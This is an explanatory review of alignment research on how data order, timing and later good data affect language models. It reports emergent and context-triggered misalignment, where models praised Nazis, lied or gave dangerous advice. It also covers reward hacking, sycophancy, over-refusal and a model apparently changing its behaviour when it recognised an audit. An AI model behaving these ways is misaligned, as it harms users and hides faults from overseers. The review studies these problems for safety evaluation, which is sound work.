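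On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on documents with good examples still did best and the one trained on documents with bad examples did worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic tests, the gaps mostly disappeared. In chat, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the model trained on neither, and on one test the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

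One explanation OpenAI considers is that documents about misalignment make the topic more prominent, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, and so help the model learn better behavior later. This would also fit the surprising result in Tice and colleagues' study, but neither group tested it directly.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found lasting effects on questions close to the documents, but only OpenAI tested agents and used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers note that they tried only one collection of documents, at one point in training, and that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They remain optimistic that other kinds of early training could work better.

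### Does alignment data work better early in pretraining?

Tice and colleagues also varied when models saw the good examples. One model saw them throughout pretraining and midtraining, another only in midtraining, and a third only in a short extra stage at the end.

In the base models, adding the documents late had the largest effect, as one would expect if recent training counts most. After post-training, the model that saw the documents throughout was slightly ahead, choosing misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only at the end. Neither comparison isolates the effect of timing, because the model that saw them throughout trained on about ten times as many tokens of these documents. Adding them only at the end therefore achieved nearly the same final result with about a tenth of the tokens.

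Each arrangement had only one training run, so a two-point gap may be noise. The reported uncertainty covers different wordings of the questions, not different training seeds. The study found that developers can get most of the benefit from a late addition to an existing base model, without repeating pretraining.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text that the researchers considered safe. The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

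Base models were safest under ordinary text generation when safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Models given safety data from the middle of pretraining also did well after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after further training on school mathematics with no safety examples, when models that started safety data at 20% gave the safest answers. Starting safety data at the beginning of pretraining was best when the researchers used a search method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful text.

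This suggests that the effects of safety data introduced fairly early may better withstand later training on other data. But the models that got safety data earlier also got more of it, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the most safety data didn't always do best.

With ordinary generation, models that had safety data earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests, although they were expected to over-refuse more. With the search method, they did refuse such requests somewhat more often.

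### How an early advantage can last

Experiments on small models can show how early training might keep its influence. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks. The model had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string, and four solved examples showed which task applied.

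Balanced training used the two tasks equally often throughout. Uneven training started with 90% of the examples from one task and gradually lowered that share to 50%. All 100 models with uneven training learned to solve new examples of both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 with balanced training did.

Next, the researchers trained the successful models to refuse one task while continuing to perform the other. Models with balanced training often refused both, at least early in this stage, while models with uneven training rarely refused the task they were supposed to perform.

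The researchers found the likely cause by disabling the second layer's attention mechanism. After balanced training, disabling it cut accuracy to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last, so both tasks depended on the same part of the network. After uneven training, it cut accuracy to 2% on the first task but left the second at 99%. Because uneven training had put the tasks in partly separate pathways, refusal training could change one with less effect on the other.

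The comparison has a selection problem because 78 of the balanced models never reached the refusal stage. The favored task also appeared more often in total than in balanced training, since a share that falls steadily from 90% to 50% averages 70%.

The paper's second experiment avoids the difference in amounts. It uses an invented language of short personal profiles with rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". For some models, the share of sentences that broke a rule rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining. For others, it stayed at 40%, so both groups saw about the same number of rule-breaking sentences in total. All the models then trained only on sentences that followed the rules.

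Afterwards, both groups almost never broke the rules when they generated text freely. But when a prompt directly called for a rule, the models that had started with mostly correct sentences gave less probability to an answer that broke it. Early exposure to the rules had a lasting benefit, even though most of the sentences at the end of pretraining broke them. With 20 seeds per arrangement, this is evidence that order has an effect, but it comes from an artificial language with simple rules. Bruijns and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to large models.

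Reinforcement learning offers another way for an early advantage to last. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (July 2026) considers a model that can earn the same reward in two ways, such as completing a task in order to help the user or completing it only for the reward. The model has a score for each strategy, and a higher score makes that strategy more likely. As in the flattery example, growth depends on both how common a strategy already is and how far its reward exceeds the average. The difference between the two strategies' scores changes in proportion to

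$$(\pi_1-\pi_2)\,(r-\bar r),$$

where π_1 and π_2 are their probabilities, r is their shared reward and r̄ is the model's average reward. As long as the model sometimes uses a worse strategy, r is above average. The more common of the two therefore pulls further ahead. Suppose a model fails 70% of the time, succeeds with good motives 20% of the time and succeeds with bad motives 10% of the time. By the time training has reduced failures to 1%, the formula gives about 92% good motives and 7% bad ones, so a ratio of 2 to 1 has become about 14 to 1. With the starting shares reversed, bad motives would win by the same margin. The rewards would look identical in both cases, but the two models could behave differently in a new situation.

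The advantage of early values doesn't last if another behavior earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time, while a cheat always works. A model that rarely cheats at first may learn the honest approach, but with enough training it switches to cheating. Early values are therefore most likely to last when later training rewards them at least as much as the alternatives. Geodesic presents the example as a source of hypotheses, not as proof that large models behave this way.

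### Can a model tell what it learned recently?

Models may also retain information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets, one after another. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. The researchers replaced each name with an invented one so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew from pretraining. Each person appeared in only one dataset, and the model trained on each dataset five times.

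The researchers then asked the model a new kind of question about each name and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. They averaged the activations for each dataset. Along one direction, the six averages lay in the exact order of training, roughly on a straight line. The direction was similar in four separate training runs with different names.

To see whether individual names carried the same information, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations. On names left out of its training, the probe could tell the first dataset from the last with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It was less accurate on datasets that were closer together in training.

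Several controls support the result. The probe's accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers mixed all six datasets from the start, used a model without the fine-tuning, or shuffled the probe's labels. The probe still worked at most positions in the text after they matched early and late names on activation size and the model's confidence. The finding held for Qwen models and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA.

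Repeating an old dataset at the end moved its average to the "most recent" position, so the direction doesn't show when the model first saw a name. But recency doesn't explain everything. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 passes on all six datasets mixed together, so that it had seen them all equally recently, and the probe could still separate the first from the last with about 63% accuracy. More training on one dataset also moved its average towards the recent end.

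A model can learn to report this information. One model was trained on two datasets in sequence, then fine-tuned on examples of such reports. It correctly identified the dataset for 80% of new names. The researchers don't claim that models use the information in ordinary conversation.

A trace of recency in the activations does not show that later training has more influence on a model's values. The datasets paired names with facts such as birthplaces and occupations and never contradicted one another, so the experiment did not test which training prevails when early and late data conflict. An experiment on values would teach opposite opinions in the first and last datasets, swap them in a second run, and count how often each model expressed each opinion.

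## Does later good data undo the broad effects of narrow bad data?

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice, while models trained on secure code did not. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled programming tasks.

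On ordinary questions, good data removes most of the misalignment that narrow bad data causes, whether a developer mixes it with the bad data or adds it afterwards. Some misalignment can remain in situations that resemble the bad examples. Adding good data afterwards seems to leave less misalignment than mixing does, but no one appears to have compared the two using the same examples.

### Good data mixed with the bad

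Dubiński and colleagues first tried a mixture in which the good and bad examples looked alike. They generated 3,000 fish recipes, each with a dangerous ingredient, such as oleander leaves, and 3,000 safe recipes without fish. They combined these into training sets with 10, 20 or 30% poisonous recipes, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each set for one epoch.

They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to cooking, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish didn't count. Each question also had a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

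When 20% of its training data was poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when it was about choosing guests for a seafood dinner. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions for any mixture, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to them even with 10% poisonous recipes.

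In the training data, every fish recipe was poisonous and every other recipe was safe, so whether a recipe contained fish perfectly predicted whether it was harmful. The models still went beyond recipes and also gave bad advice about money and boredom when the context mentioned the sea.

The second mixture combined insecure code with ordinary chat. The chat prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote helpful, harmless answers to them. To imitate the bad data, the researchers tested the models with a coding prompt that told them to write every answer as a Python string. The table shows averages over at least three seeds.

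| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small amount of chat data made the models look almost normal on ordinary questions. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o was nearly as misaligned with 20% insecure code as with 90%, and some misalignment remained with only 5%. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the bad advice, the trigger was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

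Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad data by becoming worse in general or only in contexts like those in the data. Good chat examples penalize the first solution but do little against the second, because all the code the model sees is still insecure.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar dependence on context without adding any good data. They measured how far each test question was from the center of the bad training data in the original model's internal representation. The trained model tended to give more malicious answers to closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

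Dubiński and colleagues also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts instead of adding data. The prompts ask for the bad behavior, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt that behavior in general. This too reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but the misalignment returned when a test prompt repeated the instruction. In one experiment, some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought it back.

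### Good data after the bad

In the sequential experiment, the models trained first on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples. More chat data meant less misalignment. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often.

That remnant is very small. Eight questions, each asked 100 times for each of three seeds, give 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one without the coding prompt. Still, the original GPT-4o gave none, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It also appeared when the later prompts came from the Alpaca dataset instead, again with answers by GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment under the coding prompt after about 43,000 chat examples.

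Much more misalignment survived later training in Anthropic's research on models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Dubiński and colleagues recount that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. That safety training used reinforcement learning, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but in both cases the later training worked best on prompts like those it included.

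The earlier *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported more encouraging results. A small number of correct examples restored good behavior, even when they covered a different subject from the bad ones. The study also tracked a "toxic persona" feature in the model's internal activity, which it had linked to misalignment. When a model trained on insecure code was repaired using correct health advice, this feature became less active but did not return to its original level.

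Some of these quick recoveries may be partly an artifact of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. One sequence used the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The other was safe, risky, safe.

Rao and colleagues first used safe answers that were much longer than the risky ones. With these, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, and a second round of risky advice hardly affected it. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore have been a change of style. Comparing the two training sequences doesn't isolate the effect of order either, because one used the risky answers twice and the other used the safe answers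 twice.

### Does mixing or adding good data later work better?

*Conditional misalignment* compares two arrangements: training on insecure code and then on chat data, and training on a mixture of both. They look about equally good on ordinary questions, but under the coding prompt GPT-4o's misalignment was 0.41% with the sequence and at least 22% with mixtures containing between 20 and 90% insecure code. The sequence used 6,000 insecure-code examples and 10,000 chat examples, so its overall share of insecure code, 37.5%, falls within that range.

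This is the direction one would expect if the latest training has the most influence, but the experiment was not designed to test that. Dubiński and colleagues did not match the amount of each kind of data or the training settings across the two arrangements. The second stage also started a new learning-rate schedule, which gives the chat examples more influence than they would have at the end of a single run.

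In the original experiment, GPT-4o went through OpenAI's safety training before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. This earlier training did not prevent emergent misalignment. The result matches those for ordinary forgetting, where models lost safety training most easily when other training followed it.

A matched test would train copies of one model, with identical settings, on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples and 10,000 chat examples in three arrangements: mixed, insecure code first, and insecure code last. Researchers would need to test each copy with the coding prompt as well as ordinary questions, because ordinary questions alone might show no difference between mixing the data and putting the insecure code first.

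### Interleaving as a defence

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can't always tell whether a customer's data will cause broad misalignment. As a precaution, they could add good examples to every customer's data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by spreading harmless instructions evenly through four bad datasets, on code, law, medicine and security. Each dataset had 5,400 training examples, and the researchers added harmless examples equal to 1% to 50% of that number.

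They compared a random selection of good examples with a more careful one, which looked for examples that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned one does. For each example d, they computed

$$s_d = \frac{\overline{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon},$$

where L is the average loss per token of the answer and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. The misaligned loss is an average over several models trained on the other bad datasets, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance what a customer will upload. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

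The table averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four datasets. Incoherent answers are those that scored below 50 for coherence.

| Good examples added | Misaligned, random selection | Misaligned, careful selection | Incoherent, random selection | Incoherent, careful selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
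| 20% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 29.6% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 26.4% | 13.4% |

Adding 5% good data, or 270 examples, eliminated most of the misalignment on general questions. Beyond that, careful selection mainly helped keep the answers coherent. The larger Qwen2.5-32B needed more good data. With 5% carefully selected examples, its misalignment fell from 30.3% to 4.5%, little better than the 5.2% with random ones. With 50%, it fell to 0.3%. All these scores come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

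The extra computation is modest. Training compute rises in proportion to the data added. The researchers estimate that scoring 10,000 candidate examples takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for fine-tuning runs for 100 customers.

Interleaving left the narrow bad behavior intact. On questions from the same field as the bad data, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 36% of the time with or without the 5% of carefully selected examples. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they wanted a defence that doesn't stop customers from teaching a model unusual behavior. But it is a serious limitation for anyone who receives the model's legal or medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues add that interleaving is a form of data mixing, so it may hide broad misalignment until a trigger appears instead of removing it.

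Kaczér and colleagues did not test putting the good examples at the end, so their results don't show that spreading them out is better. Position would probably matter a lot in their setup because the learning rate fell linearly to zero. If 270 good examples came at the end of the same run, they would receive only about 0.2% of the total step size, compared with nearly 5% if spread evenly. A separate training stage with its own learning rate schedule would avoid this.

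Mixing in other data can also make narrow training harder to detect from a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after narrow fine-tuning. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. For example, adding this difference to the activity of a model trained on risky financial advice made it write about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

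For models trained on false facts, adding one web document for every ten training documents greatly weakened these traces. In one small Llama model the traces almost disappeared, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In the Qwen and Gemma models that Minder and colleagues tested, the traces also shrank, but learning of the false facts declined much less. Weak traces are therefore poor evidence that mixing has stopped a model from learning the content of the narrow data.

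### Which bad traits appear first?

Different kinds of bad behavior can appear at different times in a training run, even if the data is equally bad throughout. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and mathematical data with three levels of bad content (none, mild and strong). They saved a checkpoint every two steps and had a judge model score each one from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making things up) and for malice.

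In the medical runs, hallucination rose first, to a peak of about 95, and malice peaked later, at about 40. Park and colleagues report that hallucination led by 18 to 22 checkpoints and suggest that it could serve as an early warning. Their explanation is that pretraining already gives a model the ability to make things up, whereas malice requires overcoming more of its safety training.

The size of the lead is uncertain, because the onset times in the same presentation give a shorter one. Hallucination began rising at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16, a gap of six or seven checkpoints. A rise in hallucination could also be a false alarm, since in the mathematical runs it rose above 60 but malice stayed below 1.

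These results concern the order in which behaviors appear, not the order of the training data. Hallucination would probably appear first regardless of how the examples were shuffled. The timing could still help a developer decide when to stop training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions, but stopping at step 8 preserved its performance on the task and its alignment.

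### Why every order must use the same examples

Stopping early also changes which examples the model sees, and some bad examples do far more harm than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's contribution with a formula for its influence,

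$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m,$$

where φ measures the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, w_m is the weight of example m in training, ℓ_m is that example's loss, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. An example has a large influence if learning it moves the weights in a direction that also makes misaligned answers more likely.

The researchers checked the estimates by retraining the model on selected parts of the data, using four starting points for the added weights and three shuffles for each selection. Training on one 5% of the examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% produced only 20%. Removing the most influential fifth of the full dataset lowered the rate by about 5 points, and removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost 10. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference.

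All of these examples were bad advice, and a safety classifier labelled them all harmful. The most influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these properties explained only part of the difference in influence. The ranking also varied between models, so a developer couldn't rely on removing the same examples from every model's training data.

If a researcher compared two orders of this dataset but stopped both runs after 5% of the examples, a 40-point gap could come entirely from the runs training on different examples. Completing the epoch in both runs avoids this problem, but a falling learning rate would still give the first examples larger steps than the last. Moving the most influential examples from the end to the beginning could therefore make a model more misaligned, which would be an effect of order itself. Paulo and colleagues did not measure this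 effect because they tested only which examples to include.

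## Would safety evaluations notice a change caused by order?

Ordinary safety tests are precise enough to detect the larger effects of block order, but the effect of reshuffling the data is often smaller than the test's own error. Showing that order caused a change is harder than detecting the change, because researchers have to repeat the training, and few can afford to do that many times with a large model. A refusal test of any size would miss changes in other behavior, such as how readily the model flatters its users.

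### What a test with 240 prompts can detect

The main safety test in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* had 240 harmful requests, which were the 320 in one part of HarmBench minus 80 about copyright. They are a sample of all the harmful requests people might make, so another 240 would give a somewhat different score. The typical size of this sampling error, the standard error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

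where p is the rate at which the model answers harmfully and n is the number of prompts. For a model that answers half of the requests harmfully, the error is 3.2 percentage points. For Llama before its extra training, with a rate of 5.8%, it is 1.5 points.

If researchers test two models on separate sets of 240 prompts, sampling error from both sets affects the gap between their rates. The standard error of the gap is about 4.6 points for rates near 50%, so the gap would have to be about nine points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Using the same prompts for both models is more precise, because prompts with the same verdict for both cancel out. If the verdicts differ on d of n prompts, the standard error of the gap is at most √d/n, which is 2.0 points when they differ on 24 of 240.

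Block order can produce gaps larger than this. Llama's attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across six task orders, a gap about eight times the standard error for two separate tests. Comparing the best order with the worst exaggerates the effect, but two typical orders would still differ by about 17 points.

The effect of a reshuffle is much harder to detect. Models that Chang and colleagues trained on two different shuffles typically differed by about three points. Detecting that gap in 80% of attempts would take about 4,400 prompts per model if each model were given different prompts, or about 870 if both were given the same prompts and disagreed on one in ten. Chang and colleagues could measure the effect because they used 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 answers to each.

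Most tests collect fewer answers per prompt, which adds another error. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a test with one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Decisions flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of one and 7.8% at zero. A low temperature therefore makes the test steadier, but it can hide a weakness that an attacker could exploit by repeating a question.

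Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 240 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

### How many training runs does it take to blame the order?

Suppose a developer trains one model with the safety data at the end and another with the same data spread throughout, and the second gives more harmful answers. The cause could be the position of the safety data or the random shuffle of everything else. To find out, the developer has to train several models of each kind with different shuffle seeds and compare the average rates of harmful answers.

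Let σ be the order noise, the standard deviation of the score across shuffle seeds, and Δ the true difference between the two arrangements. With n runs of each, the gap between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the experiment to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

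$$n \ge 2 \times 2.80^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Sweeney calls this the shuffle-seed budget. If the noise is 2.5 points, as it was for Llama across three seeds, detecting a two-point difference takes 25 runs per arrangement, and detecting a five-point difference takes four. With a single run per arrangement, the worse one would look better 29% of the time if the true difference were two points and 8% of the time if it were five.

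The formula treats σ as known. A developer who has to estimate it from the same few runs needs about six per side to detect the five-point difference. Three runs are also far too few to estimate σ well. If the noise is normally distributed, an estimate of 2.5 points from three runs is consistent with a true σ anywhere from 1.3 to 16 points. Detecting a two-point difference could then take anywhere from 7 to more than 900 runs per side. The same estimate from ten runs would narrow the range for σ to between 1.7 and 4.6 points.

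Sweeney's comparison of two training mixtures shows how often a single pair of runs can mislead. One mixture was half mathematics and half code, and the other was split 70 to 30. At each of three learning rates, he paired each of the 25 runs on one mixture with each of the 25 on the other, and counted how many of the 625 pairs contradicted the averages. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to his figures.

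| Learning rate | Gap in average loss | Spread between shuffles | Pairs with the wrong sign | Runs needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

At the highest learning rate, even 25 runs per mixture were too few to tell which mixture was better, because the gap between the averages was about as large as its standard error. The 70 to 30 mixture had the lower loss at the two lower rates, and the even mixture had the lower loss at the highest.

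The spread between shuffles almost quadrupled when the learning rate rose fourfold, roughly as the theory of optimizer memory predicts. A developer who uses a trial run to measure noise from data order should therefore use the learning rate planned for the real run.

Sweeney measured loss on held-out text, not behavior. The closest figure for refusals comes from Chang and colleagues, who ranked pretraining datasets by how often the resulting models answered jailbreaks. When they compared two datasets using one model each, the ranking contradicted the one based on six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. Both the pretraining run and the shuffle contributed to that noise, so order alone would probably reverse fewer rankings.

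### When the seed matters more than the data

A seed can have a large effect on much bigger models too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning test.

The range of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any dataset or training recipe the researchers had compared using single runs, and they had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. They put the test's sampling error at ±3.4 points and say the variation from training was about twice as large. Papers that report only sampling error therefore leave out what may be the larger source of uncertainty.

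They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per side, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They didn't have the resources for either. These numbers are higher than Sweeney's formula would give because they required a 90% chance of detection.

This is evidence about seeds in general rather than data order alone, because the seed also set the starting values of the added weights. The noise may not follow a bell curve, since two runs were nearly identical and the third was much worse. In the bad run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the drop came from formatting. If one run in three fails like this, an average over a few seeds depends mostly on how many of them fail.

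Other measures hardly differed among the three versions. All three reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. A developer can't assume that one measure is as noisy as another.

Repeating a run is easiest with small models. The developer of *ufakzeka-1*, which has 151 million parameters, trained with three seeds in every round of development and stopped interpreting one-point differences. For a large assistant, 25 runs on each side of a comparison would mean 50 complete post-training runs to determine whether a two-point difference is real.

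Repeating only the last stage from a saved checkpoint saves compute, but it misses any noise from the earlier stages. Measuring the noise in a smaller model saves even more, though the result applies to the large model only if both are equally sensitive.

### What an overall refusal score misses

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so developers need a separate over-refusal test, such as XSTest or OR-Bench-Hard. They may also need more seeds to measure over-refusal than to measure harmful answers. In *Safety for Whom?*, the largest gaps between seeds were 8.0 points for over-refusal and 2.3 for harmful answers. If these gaps reflect the underlying noise, detecting a difference of the same size would take about 12 times as many runs for over-refusal. The models being compared also have to be trained for equally long, because longer training could make them refuse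 fewer harmless requests while answering more harmful ones.

An unchanged refusal rate can also hide changes in which prompts the model refuses. If the model starts refusing ten prompts and starts answering ten others, the rate stays the same. To detect such changes, researchers have to run each prompt many times on both models and compare the results prompt by prompt.

Such a comparison also gives a clue to the cause. Chang and colleagues found that a model's answer rates on individual jailbreaks can identify its pretraining run. They took two models from each of 75 pretraining runs, which differed only in how their post-training data was shuffled. They then used the answer rates to match one model from each run to the closest of the 75 models in the other set. Every match was from the same pretraining run, and 98% still were when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

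If two models' refusals have a noise-corrected correlation of 0.98 across prompts, a reshuffle could explain the difference between them. A correlation of 0.81 would point to a different pretraining run, and Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 after replacing the safety data. But a high correlation can't prove that order was responsible, since anything that shifts a model's general readiness to refuse would leave the correlation high. It's also unclear how changing the block order affects the correlation.

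Behavior that appears only in certain contexts is harder to find. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, GPT-4o behaved almost normally on ordinary questions but not when the prompt resembled the insecure code it had trained on. A developer can test for this by repeating the same questions in the style of each training dataset, since it knows what those datasets contain. The test also needs many answers. After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. At that rate, a test with 240 answers has a 37% chance of finding no misaligned ones.

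Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A safety test is itself a context that a model may recognize. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior.

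A test for sycophancy needs users who push back against the model's answers, and some of those users should be right. Noise may be a problem here as well. One test in *ufakzeka-1* measured whether the model resisted a wrong number stated by the user. The released model passed 16 of 36 trials. Three seeds from the next round all did better, but their scores ranged from 21 to 29. A test this small would also vary somewhat by chance.

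The best test of expressed values is a set of opinion questions like those in *Value Drifts*. A refusal test would miss a change in political opinions if the model still answered the same requests. A test that checks only whether an answer is acceptable would also miss it, as Chen's experiment with two equally correct conventions showed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, a change the company's tests didn't measure. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

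OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of review that the update went through before release. Automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

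Data order did not cause the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have made the model sycophantic in combination. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A larger trial would not necessarily have helped. It would have reduced sampling error, but people often like being agreed with, so more user ratings could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

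Similarly, the effect of training on several tasks in sequence can't always be predicted from the effect of each task alone. Training on science questions did little harm to Llama's refusals when it came first, but far more when it came after two other tasks.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems with behavior such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would give more weight to the impressions of people who had spent time with the model. These changes would help catch a sycophantic model whatever the cause, including the order of its training data.

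### What developers test in 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's testing, report much more than a single refusal score. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in an opposite fault, "wet blanket" responses that are too discouraging or moralizing, which a test for sycophancy alone would have missed.

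Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results for harmful requests, over-refusal and political even-handedness separately. When the model worked as an agent without the product's extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested and refused malicious requests least often. Together, the two results suggest a general shift towards compliance, which someone who saw only one of them could have mistaken for a simple gain or loss.

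The same card describes a slight drop in election integrity scores as within the margin of error. If that margin reflects only the choice of questions and randomness in the answers, it doesn't measure how much the score would vary if Anthropic trained the model again.

Developers examine more than one version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company saves snapshots during training and has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots.

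Testing several snapshots can show when a behavior appeared. But the snapshots all come from one sequence of training data, so testing them can't show what another sequence would have produced. The card's section on how Anthropic evaluates its models mentions no repeat runs with other seeds, though the company may do them without publishing the results.

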